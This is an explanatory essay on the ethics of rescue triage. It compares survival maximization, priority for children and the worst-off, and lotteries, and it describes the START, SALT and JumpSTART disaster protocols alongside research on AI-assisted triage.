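# Whom Should a Rescue Machine Save First? Chance of Survival, Priority for Children and the Worst-off, and the Refusal to Rank Lives

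## What must a rescuer decide when not everyone can be saved?

Rescuers sometimes can't help everyone who needs it. A lifeguard sees two swimmers go under at opposite ends of a beach, or a hospital gets one donor heart and has several patients who will die without it. Triage is the medical term for deciding the order in which to treat people who need urgent help when they can't all be treated at once. Philosophers, doctors and disaster planners disagree about what the order should be. The question also matters to engineers, because software already shapes some of these choices and autonomous machines may one day make others.

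In the 2004 science fiction film *I, Robot*, two cars plunge into deep water. One holds Del Spooner, a Chicago police detective, and the other a 12-year-old girl, listed on IMDb as Sarah. A passing robot has time to save only one of them. It calculates a 45 percent chance of survival for Spooner and 11 percent for Sarah, and it rescues Spooner while he screams at it to save her. Sarah drowns, and Spooner blames the robot. According to a Daily Beast article about the scene, he grants that saving him was "the logical choice" but insists that "an 11 percent probability of survival is more than enough" and that a human being would have known it. The article expresses doubt that a human would have known, and the film offers no evidence either way.

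### Four answers

The robot saved the person most likely to live. Its general rule, survival maximization, is to send scarce help wherever it produces the most expected lives saved (defined below). Rescuers who follow this rule should lose fewer people over the years than rescuers who don't, which is a strong point in its favor. The trouble is that it reduced Sarah's chance of living from about one in nine to zero. In every accident of this kind, it would likewise leave the person with the poorer odds no chance.

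Spooner wanted the robot to save the child. People who agree with him tend to have one of two reasons. Some count life-years, the years a person can expect to live if rescued, and Sarah, at 12, has more of them ahead of her than a grown man. Others hold the fair innings view, that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, so people who have lived less have a stronger claim to rescue. The two views would differ if Sarah had an illness that would kill her at 15. Someone counting life-years would then have little reason to prefer her, while a believer in fair innings would think her claim as strong as before.

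Another answer is to save whoever is worst off. Priority to the worst-off is the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off, so who should have priority depends largely on what "worse off" means. In the film, Sarah is worse off than Spooner in two senses, because she is nearer to death and has had less of a life. If she had the 45 percent chance of survival and a man of 70 had the 11 percent chance, it would not be obvious who was worse off, because he would be nearer to death but she would have had less of a life. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) describes a real version of this problem. The agency allocates donor organs in the UK, and its working group considered several ways to move children up the queue for adult hearts. One would have been easy to put into practice, but the group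 thought it unfair because it placed "urgent" children above "super-urgent" adults, who are in a higher band of medical urgency.

The last answer is to refuse to rank the two. Under the equal-chance rule, each person in need gets the same probability of rescue, for example by a coin toss. The argument is that Spooner and Sarah each stand to lose everything and neither life is worth more than the other, so neither should be certain to lose. A weighted lottery is a compromise in which a random draw gives people or groups unequal chances, set by numbers, prognosis or need. Drawing lots is a way of deciding, which makes it different from failing to choose. The Daily Beast describes an experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in which a robot had to keep stand-ins for humans out of danger. With one stand-in at risk, it succeeded. With two at risk, it failed to settle on either in 42 percent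 of cases and lost both, whereas a coin toss would have sent it towards one of them.

### Survival if what?

Chance of survival is the estimated probability that a person lives if given the scarce help. To judge where help does the most good, a rescuer needs to know the survival gain, which is the chance of survival with help minus the chance without it. The chance with help is not enough by itself, because some people would live anyway.

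In an invented example with two casualties, Ana has a 90 percent chance of living with treatment and 80 percent without, while Ben has 50 percent with treatment and 5 percent without. Ana is more likely to survive, but treating her raises her chance by only 10 percentage points, whereas treating Ben raises his by 45. Expected lives saved is the sum of these survival gains for everyone who gets help, so survival maximization picks Ben. The distinction between chance of survival and survival gain makes no practical difference in the film, because a person trapped in a sinking car presumably has almost no chance without rescue, which makes the two nearly equal.

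Real rules may use chance of survival as an entry requirement and rank people by something else. Zalewska (2018), in *Heart Transplantation*, described the UK's policy on donor hearts at the time, which the agency has since replaced. The policy was meant to balance good outcomes against priority for the sickest candidate. A patient needed an estimated chance of better than 50 percent of surviving the first year, so Spooner, at 45 percent, and Sarah, at 11 percent, would not have qualified. Those who did qualify were ranked by factors such as urgency, age category, distance from the donor, blood group and waiting time.

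### Facts, claims and authority

Arguments about rescue tend to conflate three questions, namely whom the rescuer can save, who has the strongest claim to be saved, and who may decide. Measurement helps a great deal with the first question but does not settle the second. Someone could answer both correctly and still have no right to impose the answer on everyone else.

The robot's percentages cover only the facts about each person's chance of survival. Spooner's complaint that 11 percent was "more than enough" concerns Sarah's claim to be rescued. His shouting at the time raises the question of who had the authority to decide, since he was trying to give up his own place. The film's robots follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and the Second requires it to obey human orders unless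 they conflict with the First. Under a literal reading, the robot would violate the First Law whichever person it left behind, so that law could not settle the choice. Arguably, the Second Law then required the robot to obey Spooner.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) studies a similar conflict in a simulated search-and-rescue world, where a user orders a rescue vehicle to fetch one particular victim. On the way, the vehicle may come across other victims whom nobody told it to save. Every victim has a deadline, and each detour takes time. The vehicle may be able to rescue a stranger and still reach the assigned victim, or the assigned victim may die because of the detour. Knowing every deadline would let the vehicle work out whom it could reach, but would not settle whether a machine may depart from its orders to save someone its user never mentioned.

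All three questions came up in the British dispute over hearts. For years the UK offered hearts from donors aged 16 or over to urgent adult patients first and to urgent children only afterwards. Rushton (2025), a statistician at the agency, found that children on the urgent list did worse than adults on it. The working group reported that among patients listed as urgent between April 2018 and March 2023, 19 percent of the children had died by one year, against 12 percent of the adults. Rushton also found that survival after a transplant was generally very good in every age group, so a rule based on that measure gave no strong reason to prefer adults.

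None of this shows that a child should go ahead of an equally sick adult. The working group's members thought the British public might want children to come first where the law permits it, but this was their impression, not a survey result. The group had 14 members: eight heart specialists and surgeons, three of the agency's staff, two people who had received hearts and the mother of a child who had. They met twice, by video, and could only make recommendations. More than a year later, on December 2, 2026, the agency announced that children in urgent need would get suitable hearts from adult donors ahead of adults from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The agency expects child heart transplants to rise by a third. Children's heart doctors and patients' families had pressed for the change,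 and members of Parliament had raised it in debates the month before.

### Choosing whom to rescue and choosing whom to harm

Spooner's robot did not put anyone in the water, so the accident would have killed whichever of the two it left. Alongside the film, The Daily Beast discusses a driverless car that is about to hit three children and can avoid them only by swerving into five adults in the next lane. Both cases involve people of various ages, some of whom will die, but the adults are in no danger unless the car turns towards them. Many moral theories hold that killing someone is much harder to justify than failing to save someone. On those theories, the swerve needs a stronger justification than the robot's choice of whom to rescue.

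The difference also changes what counts as doing nothing. A car's default is to brake and stay in its lane, and defenders of that default can say that the car did not redirect the danger onto anyone new. A lifeguard has no comparable default, because doing nothing lets everyone drown.

Psychologists have mostly studied choices about whom to save through the trolley problem, in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several others from a runaway trolley. A standing criticism is that these studies set acting for the greater number against not acting at all, so researchers can't tell someone who objects to sacrificing people from someone who merely dislikes intervening. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) designed the robot lifeguard experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism* to avoid this problem. They used a boating accident in which the lifeguard can reach either two drunken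 motorboaters who caused the crash or the fisherman they ran into. Both options are active rescues, so a preference for inaction can't explain anyone's choice.

Some norms therefore apply only to choosing whom to rescue, or only to choosing whom to harm. A ban on sacrificing bystanders can forbid a car to swerve, but it doesn't help a lifeguard choose which swimmer to rescue. A coin toss is a reasonable way to choose between two drowning people, but a very strange way for a car to decide whether to leave its lane. Some cases fall in between and are hard to classify, such as a doctor taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Still, what people want from a swerving car is weak evidence of what they want from a rescue robot.

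### Where machines come into it

The machines closest to such choices in late 2026 are more ordinary than the film's robot, and the ones with the most influence over who lives are waiting lists. The heart policy that Zalewska set out is a fixed sequence simple enough to follow by hand. For patients on the urgent lists, it generally ends in a named person. Surgeons can decline the offer, and for less urgent cases the hospital picks the patient itself. But no doctor compares the patient at the top of the national list with the one just below, because the people who wrote the sequence made that comparison in advance. For livers, the UK has gone further since 2018 and ranks patients by a survival score, which is computed from medical data and represents a patient's predicted survival or survival gain.

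Triage aids mostly advise, and those that work from the air are still largely prototypes. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews drone swarms in disasters and finds that most tests rely on healthy volunteers, simulated injuries and small samples. In one study, drones estimating heart rate were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and got no usable reading in a third of recordings. Another system, the Aerial Remote Triage System, sorts casualties by major bleeding, ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life, and gives them spoken instructions through one-way audio. It has a separate violet category for cases in which it would be unethical to declare someone dead from a distance. As Longo points out, a protocol like this contains decisions about who matters first before any human supervisor has looked at the screen. The order in which a display presents cases also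 affects which one the supervisor sees first, so a system that is said only to advise can have more influence than that description suggests.

Emergency dispatch raises the same worry whenever two callers need the one free ambulance. Longo notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems for emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Those duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

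Search robots mostly look for people and leave humans to decide whom to save first. Sundvall and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human users controlled most rescue robots. Longo describes a swarm that may search, map and detect hazards on its own while human operators keep authority over rescue priorities. But where a robot looks affects whom it finds. *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a four-legged robot, tested in simulation, that uses tentative sightings of victims to help choose which unexplored area to enter next. It confirms a victim only after repeated evidence. Its search order could decide which victims get help in time, even though it never compares two people.

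Driverless cars are different, because no human can approve a manoeuvre in the last half second. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities. If one ever had to choose between two pedestrians, it would be acting rather than advising, and it would be choosing whom to hit.

The closest thing so far to the film's scene is a set of test questions. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) examines robots whose decisions come from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and makes them choose between two people. In one scenario, the robot must give the only respirator in a laboratory full of toxic fumes to either a younger student or an older adult. The scenarios make the consequences equally bad for both people, so a consistent preference for the student could not come from an estimate of who was more likely to survive.

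## What does saving by chance of survival require, and what justifies it?

The robot in *I, Robot* had time for only one rescue, so it needed only to compare two percentages. In most emergencies, people also differ in how long it takes to help them and in how likely they are to survive without help. A rescuer who follows survival maximization therefore needs to know each person's survival gain and the time or equipment that helping them would take. The rule is to choose the group with the largest total survival gain among all the groups the rescuer could manage to help.

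In symbols, let pᵢ be person i's chance with help, qᵢ the chance without it, tᵢ the time that helping them takes, and T the time available. The rescuer picks the group S that

maximizes Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) over everyone in S, provided that Σ tᵢ ≤ T.

Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. *Estimate Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) sets out the standard form, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pack the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Here the minutes are the weights and the survival gains are the values.

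Suppose a rescuer has 20 minutes and three people are trapped.

| Person | Minutes needed | Chance without help | Chance with help | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

C has the best chance with help and the largest gain from it, so a rescuer who goes to the highest chance first will spend all 20 minutes on C. But freeing both A and B takes 15 minutes and adds 0.9 expected survivors, against 0.8 for freeing C. Counting the people left behind, an average of 1.3 of the three survive if the rescuer frees A and B, and 1.2 if the rescuer frees C. The rule therefore favors freeing A and B, even though this leaves C, who has the best prognosis, trapped.

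Strictly, the rescuer has to compare whole groups of people, because ranking individuals by gain per minute can give the wrong answer. The ranking works here, putting B first, then A, then C. But if help raised C's chance from 0 to 0.95, C would still rank last. Saving C would nevertheless be better than saving A and B, because freeing A and B would leave five minutes that nobody can use. Comparing groups is easy with three people, but with 30 there are more than a billion possible groups, which is one reason to use software.

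The example also assumes that nobody's chances fall while they wait. In a collapsed building, chances fall quickly, so the order of the visits matters too. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025), a survey of planning research, reports that planners often treat search and rescue as an "orienteering problem", which means finding the route that collects the most value before time runs out.

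Military planners face the same trade-off. In *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming*, Chapman, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe software for evacuating wounded soldiers and point out that one patient in the "Immediate" category can use up resources that might have saved several in the "Urgent" category. On simulated data, their software reduced casualties by about 36 percent on average compared with standard methods. One of its formulas scores each evacuation as the patient's injury severity minus travel time. This is only a proxy for survival gain, since a very badly injured soldier may be beyond help.

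### When everyone needs the same thing

If each patient needs exactly one bed or one ventilator, there is no packing problem, and a simple ranking is enough. Sarvet, Laurendeau and Stensrud (2024), in *Optimal regimes with limited resources*, give the formal result, which is to treat people in order of survival gain until the beds run out or the next person would gain nothing.

This differs from the two rankings people tend to choose, "highest chance first", which uses only p, and "sickest first", which uses only q. Sarvet and colleagues compared a sickest-first ranking with a ranking by estimated gain, using data on 13,011 deteriorating patients whom British hospitals had assessed for intensive care. A bed was free on arrival for only 27.3 percent of them. At realistic levels of scarcity, ranking by gain consistently left more patients alive after 90 days than ranking the sickest first.

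Only about half the patients seemed to gain from prompt admission. Under a rule modelled on New York's plan for sharing out ventilators, an estimated 14.1 patients in a group of 20 survived with 5 beds and 13.3 with 20 beds, so admission apparently harmed some patients. These estimates come from hospital records and could be wrong if the doctors who chose whom to admit acted on something the records leave out.

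Ranking by gain favours the healthier patient in some cases and the sicker patient in others, and which is more common depends on the treatment. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, consider a ventilator that multiplies every patient's chance of survival by the same factor. If it doubles them, a patient at 40 percent gains 40 points and a patient at 20 percent gains 20, so the healthier one gets it. A planner who put the worst-off first would choose the other. In the earlier example, the sicker patient, Ben, came first because Ana would probably have lived anyway.

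The gain from help is the right quantity to use, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that gains are much harder to estimate than the risk people face without help, and that past data can't directly confirm the estimates. This is because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the ventilator.

### The film's choice as a policy

A single rescue can easily fail whether the robot goes to the person with a 45 percent chance of survival or the one with an 11 percent chance, so the case for the rule is clearer over many rescues. In 1,000 accidents like the one in the film, where everyone left in the water dies, a robot that always goes to the person with the 45 percent chance would save about 450 people. One that always goes to the person with the 11 percent chance would save about 110, and one that tosses a coin each time would save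 about 280.

The 340 extra survivors are a net figure. Among the 1,000 people the first robot leaves behind, about 110 would have lived if it had gone to them. A defender of the rule must be able to justify it to those 110 as well as to the 450.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody escapes unaided. Suppose Spooner had a 40 percent chance of freeing himself. Rescuing him would then add only 5 percentage points to his chance of survival, while rescuing Sarah would still add 11 to hers. Over 1,000 accidents, going to Spooner would leave about 450 people alive. Going to Sarah would leave about 510 alive, including 400 men who freed themselves and 110 girls whom the robot rescued. A robot that compared only the chances with help would go to Spooner, which would be the wrong choice by its own standard.

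### Why more survivors might be better

The most direct argument for the rule has four premises:

1. Each person's survival matters, and matters as much as anyone else's.
2. Two people surviving is therefore better than one surviving, if nothing else differs.
3. When the outcome is uncertain, a rescue counts in proportion to how much it raises the chance of survival.
4. A rescuer with no special duty to any of the victims should bring about the best expected result.

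Utilitarians accept all of this because they hold that the right action is the one expected to produce the greatest good (*Utilitarianism and the pandemic*). Non-utilitarians can also think that numbers matter. *Setting priorities fairly in response to Covid-19* (Wasserman, Persad and Millum 2020) describes saving more lives as common ground among many ethical theories. It cites Elizabeth Anscombe, a firmly non-utilitarian philosopher, who doubted that anyone has a duty to save the larger group but accepted "because there are more" as a good reason for doing so.

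Doctors may hesitate to accept the fourth premise, because medical ethics traditionally tells them to act for the patient in front of them. Wasserman and colleagues reply that a doctor with more patients than ventilators will fail at least one of them, so this duty can't settle the matter. The deeper dispute is over the second premise. Some philosophers deny that separate deaths add up to a larger loss, because no one person suffers the total loss. Much of the case for lotteries starts from this denial.

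Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon have developed a different argument, which is meant to avoid adding lives together. Two people are stranded on one rock and one person on another. If the rescuer tosses a coin to choose between the rocks, the second person in the pair can object that the rescuer is acting exactly as if they weren't there. Giving that person's life the same weight as the others means letting it break the tie.

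Spooner and Sarah are one against one, so no extra person breaks the tie, but someone who thinks this way could compare their complaints instead. Sarah could complain of losing an 11 percent chance of survival and Spooner of losing a 45 percent chance, so the rescuer would save Spooner. This matches survival maximization in the film but not in the 20-minute example. There, C would lose a 0.8 chance, more than A (0.5) or B (0.4), so a rescuer who refuses to combine complaints has to save C and accept fewer expected survivors. On this reading, equal respect for each person supports only part of the rule.

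### Choosing without knowing one's place

The argument that comes closest to justifying the whole formula without adding up different people's welfare borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. On this idea, a rule is fair if people would choose it behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Each person supposes that they are equally likely to be any of the victims and wants the best chance of staying alive.

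Someone behind the veil, with an even chance of being Spooner or Sarah, has a 22.5 percent chance of living if the robot goes to the person with the better odds, 14 percent if it tosses a coin and 5.5 percent if it goes to the person with the worse odds. In the 20-minute example, the chance is about 43 percent if the rescuer frees A and B and 40 percent if the rescuer frees C. Choosers who think only about their own lives will always choose survival maximization, because each person's chance of living behind the veil is the expected number of survivors divided by the number of victims.

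Most people asked to reason this way agree. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, asked 763 people in the UK to choose a policy for allocating ventilators, knowing that a relative would need a ventilator but not whether the relative's chances of survival would be high or low. Ninety percent chose to treat the patient with the better prognosis.

Philosophers have argued over this use of the veil since the 1990s, when John Harris attacked a version proposed by Peter Singer and three co-authors. *QALYs and the original position*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, describes the exchange. Harris held that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so people behind the veil would have no reason to think that one victim had more at stake than another. That may well be true, but it doesn't refute the argument from chances, because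 a person can think every life equally precious and still prefer a 22.5 percent chance of keeping their own to a 14 percent chance.

Harris also argued that a random draw leaves everyone eligible to survive, whereas a maximizing rule leaves only half eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues, in *Another peep behind the veil*, answered that eligibility has no value in itself: "A 100% chance of a 50% chance is still only a 50% chance."

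Another worry is that people behind the veil might be cautious. Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement with the best worst outcome, but this is hard to apply when the worst outcome for everyone is death, as the Pomona notes observe. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that a proper account of risk-taking leads to giving extra weight to the worse off. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that the method sometimes recommends what every rational individual involved would reject. This dispute hardly matters in a plain rescue, where the only possible outcomes are living and dying, because even a very cautious person wants the higher chance of living.

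### People who do know their place

Real people often know a lot about which victim they would be. Someone born with cystic fibrosis, a disease that damages the lungs, may expect to do worse on a ventilator than most other patients, in this emergency and in the next one. If a ventilator would raise her chance of survival by 30 points and that of everyone she competes with by 60, she loses every time. Someone who develops lung disease at age 60 has at least had decades in which the rule would have worked in their favour, whereas she has had none.

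Harris had made a similar complaint in 1987 about ranking patients by their expected quality of life. *The "Double Jeopardy" Objection to QALYs* (2014) quotes him describing low priority for treatment as "a second and perhaps graver misfortune" on top of the disability itself. The complaint also applies to ranking patients by their chance of survival whenever a disability lowers that chance.

A defender of the veil can reply that its purpose is to stop people from favouring rules that suit them, and that it constrains the healthy as much as the sick. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that it has this effect, reporting that people who reason this way about scarce treatment are less inclined to favour their own interests. But the woman with cystic fibrosis can object without being biased. She can say that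 hypothetical agreement, in a situation where she might have been healthy, is a poor reason for her to accept a rule that in fact never helps her.

Other replies depend on what would replace the rule. During the pandemic, the disability advocate Ari Ne'eman defended giving ventilators on a first-come, first-served basis. Wasserman and colleagues think disabled people would do worse under that system, because it would save fewer people overall and disabled people are unlikely to reach the front of the queue. This argument seems good against queues but is weaker against a lottery, where arriving early is no advantage.

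They also insist on judging patients individually. A patient with cystic fibrosis whose lungs work better than average should be ranked by her lung function, not her diagnosis. Many disabilities don't affect survival. If the rule counts only lives, a blind patient and a sighted patient have the same priority when treatment would raise their chances of survival equally. They answer Ne'eman's charge that disabled people who support such rules fail in solidarity by arguing that disabled people may feel as much solidarity with their families or religious communities as with other disabled people, and are free to back a rule that improves their own access to treatment.

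These replies shrink the group that keeps losing, but some people remain in it. The strength of their complaint probably depends on how many more people would die if they were given a chance. In 1,000 contests between gains of 50 and 45 points, tossing a coin would save about 25 fewer lives than following the rule. With gains of 60 and 30 points, it would save about 150 fewer. It would be reasonable to treat the small difference as a tie but not the large one. Wasserman and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that reasonable protocols can differ over how large a gap in prognosis must be to count.

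### Lives, years or healthy years

So far the goal has been to save the most lives, but everyone dies eventually, so we must specify how long someone has to survive to count as saved. A hospital might count patients who leave alive, or those still alive a year later. It could also count life-years, or quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which multiply each year by a weight between 0 (as bad as being dead) and 1 (full health). In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord give the example of blindness, which is commonly weighted at 0.5, so 20 years of blindness count the same as 10 years in full health.

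The choice can change everything. Here are four invented patients who need the same ventilator and will die without it.

| Patient | Chance of leaving hospital alive | Chance of being alive after a year | Years expected if they leave hospital | Quality weight | Expected life-years | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga, advanced cancer | 90% | about 0% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
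| Hugo | 80% | 80% | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruth, blind | 60% | 60% | 40 | 0.5 | 24 | 12 |
| Sam | 50% | 50% | 30 | 1 | 15 | 15 |

Olga gets the ventilator if the hospital counts discharges, Hugo if it counts people alive after a year, Ruth if it counts life-years, and Sam if it counts QALYs. Advocates of maximizing don't always distinguish these measures. According to BioEdge, *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* recommends maximizing QALYs, and then gives priority in intensive care to patients with the highest chance of survival and the shortest treatment, on the ground that this saves the most lives. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that those two factors increase the number of survivors, whereas a longer life expectancy or less disability only increases the benefit to each survivor.

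Few people would want Olga to come first. Wasserman and colleagues give the most weight to surviving the present illness, but would also give priority to patients likely to live more than a few weeks or months afterwards.

Counting every year is more contentious, but it has precedent. Walker (2020), in *Triage in Pandemic*, notes that guidelines for allocating donor lungs consider how much longer a patient is expected to live with a transplant than without one. The Pomona notes apply the veil to a similar case, in which one heart could give Otto 20 more years or Richard 38. The two men are tied if only lives count, but someone equally likely to be either man can expect an average of 19 more years if the heart goes to Richard and 14.5 if a coin decides.

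The veil supports counting lives more firmly than counting life-years, because a person behind it may be cautious. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person who will live 50 more years or two people who will live 20 more years each. Saving the one gives more life-years, 50 against 40. But a person who might be any of the three has a two-thirds chance of living if the rescuer saves the pair and only a one-third chance otherwise. That person could sensibly prefer the better chance of living to a higher average number of years.

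Counting life-years also brings back the disability objection for people whose condition doesn't affect the emergency. Wasserman and colleagues describe a woman with Down syndrome who arrives at a hospital alongside someone of the same age, both struggling to breathe. Her life expectancy is probably shorter, so a rule that maximizes life-years would put her second. But she has probably also had a harder life, which is a reason to put her first if the worst-off have priority. Wasserman and colleagues regard how to balance these two considerations as an open question. They don't have this doubt about age, because a younger patient usually has more years to gain and has lived fewer.

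If rescuers count QALYs, the objection applies even when both patients would live equally long. In an example from *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, two people have the same life-extending operation, but one has a disability, so each of that person's years counts as 0.7. Ten more years then count as 7 QALYs for that person and 10 for the other. The weights are also suspect. Wasserman and colleagues note that the public often thinks disabilities are much worse than disabled people find them, and that some of the hardship comes from unjust treatment. Schneider (2021) points out in *The QALY is ableist* that some health states have negative weights, although most people living in them consider their lives well worth living. A rescuer who took those weights literally would leave such a person to die even if nobody else needed rescue.

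Beckstead and Ord offer the best defence of QALYs, which is that every alternative also has an ugly consequence. In their example, a clinic can treat only one of two 20-year-olds. Alice would live 45 more years, blind. Beth could have either 60 more years, blind, or 35 in full health, and she prefers the 35. Choosing Alice's 45 years over Beth's 60 would favour the smaller benefit. Giving Beth the 60 years instead of the 35 would override her wishes and benefit no one. Choosing Beth's 35 healthy years over Alice's 45 would discriminate against Alice for being blind. Someone who avoids all three mistakes has to prefer Beth's 35 years to her 60, Beth's 60 to Alice's 45, and Alice's 45 to Beth's 35, which is circular.

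A rescuer who counts only lives avoids the charge of discrimination, because each of the three treatments saves one person. But that rescuer has to treat Alice's gain of 45 years and Beth's gain of 60 as a tie, and Beckstead and Ord find it implausible to toss a coin when Beth would gain 15 more years.

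## What do triage protocols and disaster rules tell rescuers to do?

At a train crash or a bombing, nobody has time to work out how much treatment would improve each victim's chance of survival, let alone how many years of life it would save. The first ambulance crew does a few physical checks on each person, ties on a colored tag and moves to the next. The rescuers who follow use the tag colors to decide whom to treat first. Hoag Hospital and the fire department of Newport Beach, California, developed START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), one of the best-known sets of checks in the United States. It usually takes less than a minute per victim.

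### How START works

Illinois EMSC's *Pediatric Disaster Triage Training Scenarios* (2016), a booklet from the state's program for children's emergency care, sets out the steps.

1. Walking. The responder sends everyone who can walk to a separate area for minor injuries, where someone will examine them more closely later.
2. Breathing. If a person who can't walk is not breathing, the responder repositions them to open the airway. If breathing starts, the tag is "immediate." If it doesn't, the tag is "expectant/deceased" and the responder moves on. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute is also "immediate."
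3. Circulation. The tag is "immediate" if the responder can't feel a pulse at the wrist, or if color takes more than two seconds to return to a fingertip after the responder presses it.
4. Response to commands. A person who can't follow a simple instruction is "immediate." One who can is "delayed."

The responder stops at the first step that settles the tag. Apart from opening airways, the only treatment at this stage is an attempt to control bleeding in the "immediate" group. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, defines the four categories this way:

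| Category | Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Green | Fairly light injuries, unlikely to get worse over days |
| Delayed | Yellow | Serious injuries that should not get much worse for several hours |
| Immediate | Red | Needs care within minutes, or an hour at most, to survive |
| Expectant | Black | Unlikely to survive, given the injuries, the care available or both |

Illinois EMSC describes the aim of disaster triage as finding people with life-threatening injuries who also have the best chance of surviving them. But START's checks measure urgency much more than prognosis. In the booklet's practice exercise, an explosion at a school leaves a teenage girl impaled on shelf brackets. She is unresponsive, has no pulse and breathes eight times a minute. A teenage boy has burns on his face and is breathing fast, but he knows his name and remembers what happened. The right tag for both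 is red. His chance of survival is presumably far better than hers, yet START gives a crew with one ambulance no way to choose between them. In effect, START puts the sickest first and excludes only people who still don't breathe once their airway is open.

Most other systems have the same gap. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner et al., 2008) reviewed nine of them and found that most sort people into four or five broad groups. The exception was the Sacco Triage Method, a proprietary computer algorithm that gives each patient a priority number based on physical signs and the resources available. This is much closer to the knapsack calculation, in which a rescuer compares what each use of the available minutes would achieve. In its creators' simulations, the Sacco method took about 45 seconds per patient, compared with 30 for START, and produced more expected survivors. But the same expert panel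 helped develop and test the method, and the test patients came from ordinary accidents.

START's record is mixed. After a US train crash in 2002, researchers compared the tags of 132 patients with what later happened to them. Responders had tagged 64 correctly, rated 65 as more urgent than they were, and rated three as less urgent. Each unnecessary red tag can delay treatment for someone who needs it within minutes. Lerner and colleagues cite a review of mass casualty incidents in which outcomes got worse almost in proportion to over-tagging.

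START did better in a study of 1,144 ordinary trauma patients, where it picked out 85 percent of the critically injured and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the rest. Still, there is no agreed way to tell whether a disaster tag was correct, so it is hard to say how good any of these systems is.

### People who are expected to die

A black tag under START can mean that a victim is either dead or dying. In Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised*, a responder named Juntunen points out that a passer-by who sees a black-tagged victim breathing will be confused. Juntunen once had to leave a dying victim: "I had to move to another patient for whom we had resources."

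SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) separates the two groups. Lerner and colleagues' committee assembled it in 2008 from parts of existing systems, as a proposed national guideline for the United States. The responder first asks everyone who can walk to go to a particular spot, then asks the others to wave. The responder then checks people individually, starting with those who lie still or are obviously bleeding heavily, then those who wave, then those who walked. SALT does not treat walking as proof of a minor injury, because critics of older systems had complained that some walkers have serious ones.

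Before choosing a tag, the responder gives any quick treatment that might save a life, such as stopping heavy bleeding, opening the airway, releasing air trapped around a lung or injecting an antidote. Anyone who still isn't breathing gets a black tag. The responder then checks whether each remaining person responds purposefully, has a pulse in a limb, is breathing without distress and has any major bleeding under control. People who pass all four checks are "delayed" or "minimal." If someone fails any check, the responder follows the flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* and judges whether that person is likely to "survive given current resources." Those who are get a red tag, and the rest get a gray tag, SALT's color for "expectant."

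This means a SALT responder can pass by someone who is still breathing, which a START responder would not do. It also means the tag depends on who else is hurt and how much help has come. Lerner and colleagues compare two crews that each face 30 victims, one with 4 ambulances and the other with 16. With the same injuries, the impaled girl might get a red tag from the crew with 16 ambulances and a gray tag from the crew with 4.

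The flowchart gives no figure for "likely." If it meant better than even, both Spooner and Sarah would get gray tags, and a rescuer with room for one might help neither. That can't be the intention, because the gray category is meant to free resources for people who are more likely to be saved. It makes more sense to read "likely" as a comparison with the other victims.

A beginner may find this hard to judge, so the committee allows less experienced responders to leave out the gray category and use red until someone more expert arrives. It also wants gray-tagged people to be easy to find again, because their priority should rise if more help comes. For START, Illinois EMSC similarly tells crews to reassess everyone tagged "expectant/deceased" after finishing critical treatment of the red and yellow groups, except people whose injuries are clearly unsurvivable. HHS recommends palliative care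 and pain relief in the meantime.

### Why a child gets extra breaths

Lou Romig, a doctor at Miami Children's Hospital, developed a version of START for children in 1995, called JumpSTART. The most important change is at the second step. Under START, an adult who doesn't breathe after the responder opens the airway gets a black tag, and the responder moves on. Under JumpSTART, the responder checks a child in the same condition for a pulse and, if there is one, gives five breaths through a mask, which takes about 15 seconds. The child gets a red tag if breathing starts and a black tag if it doesn't.

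Illinois EMSC gives a physical reason for this rule, not that children matter more. Children have weak muscles between the ribs, and their airways block easily, so they can stop breathing quickly while their hearts are still beating. For a short time, a few breaths may be enough to start them breathing again. This implies that an adult who has stopped breathing is usually closer to death, so the same 15 seconds would do less good. For a rescuer trying to maximize survival, the breaths take little time and may greatly improve the child's chance of survival.

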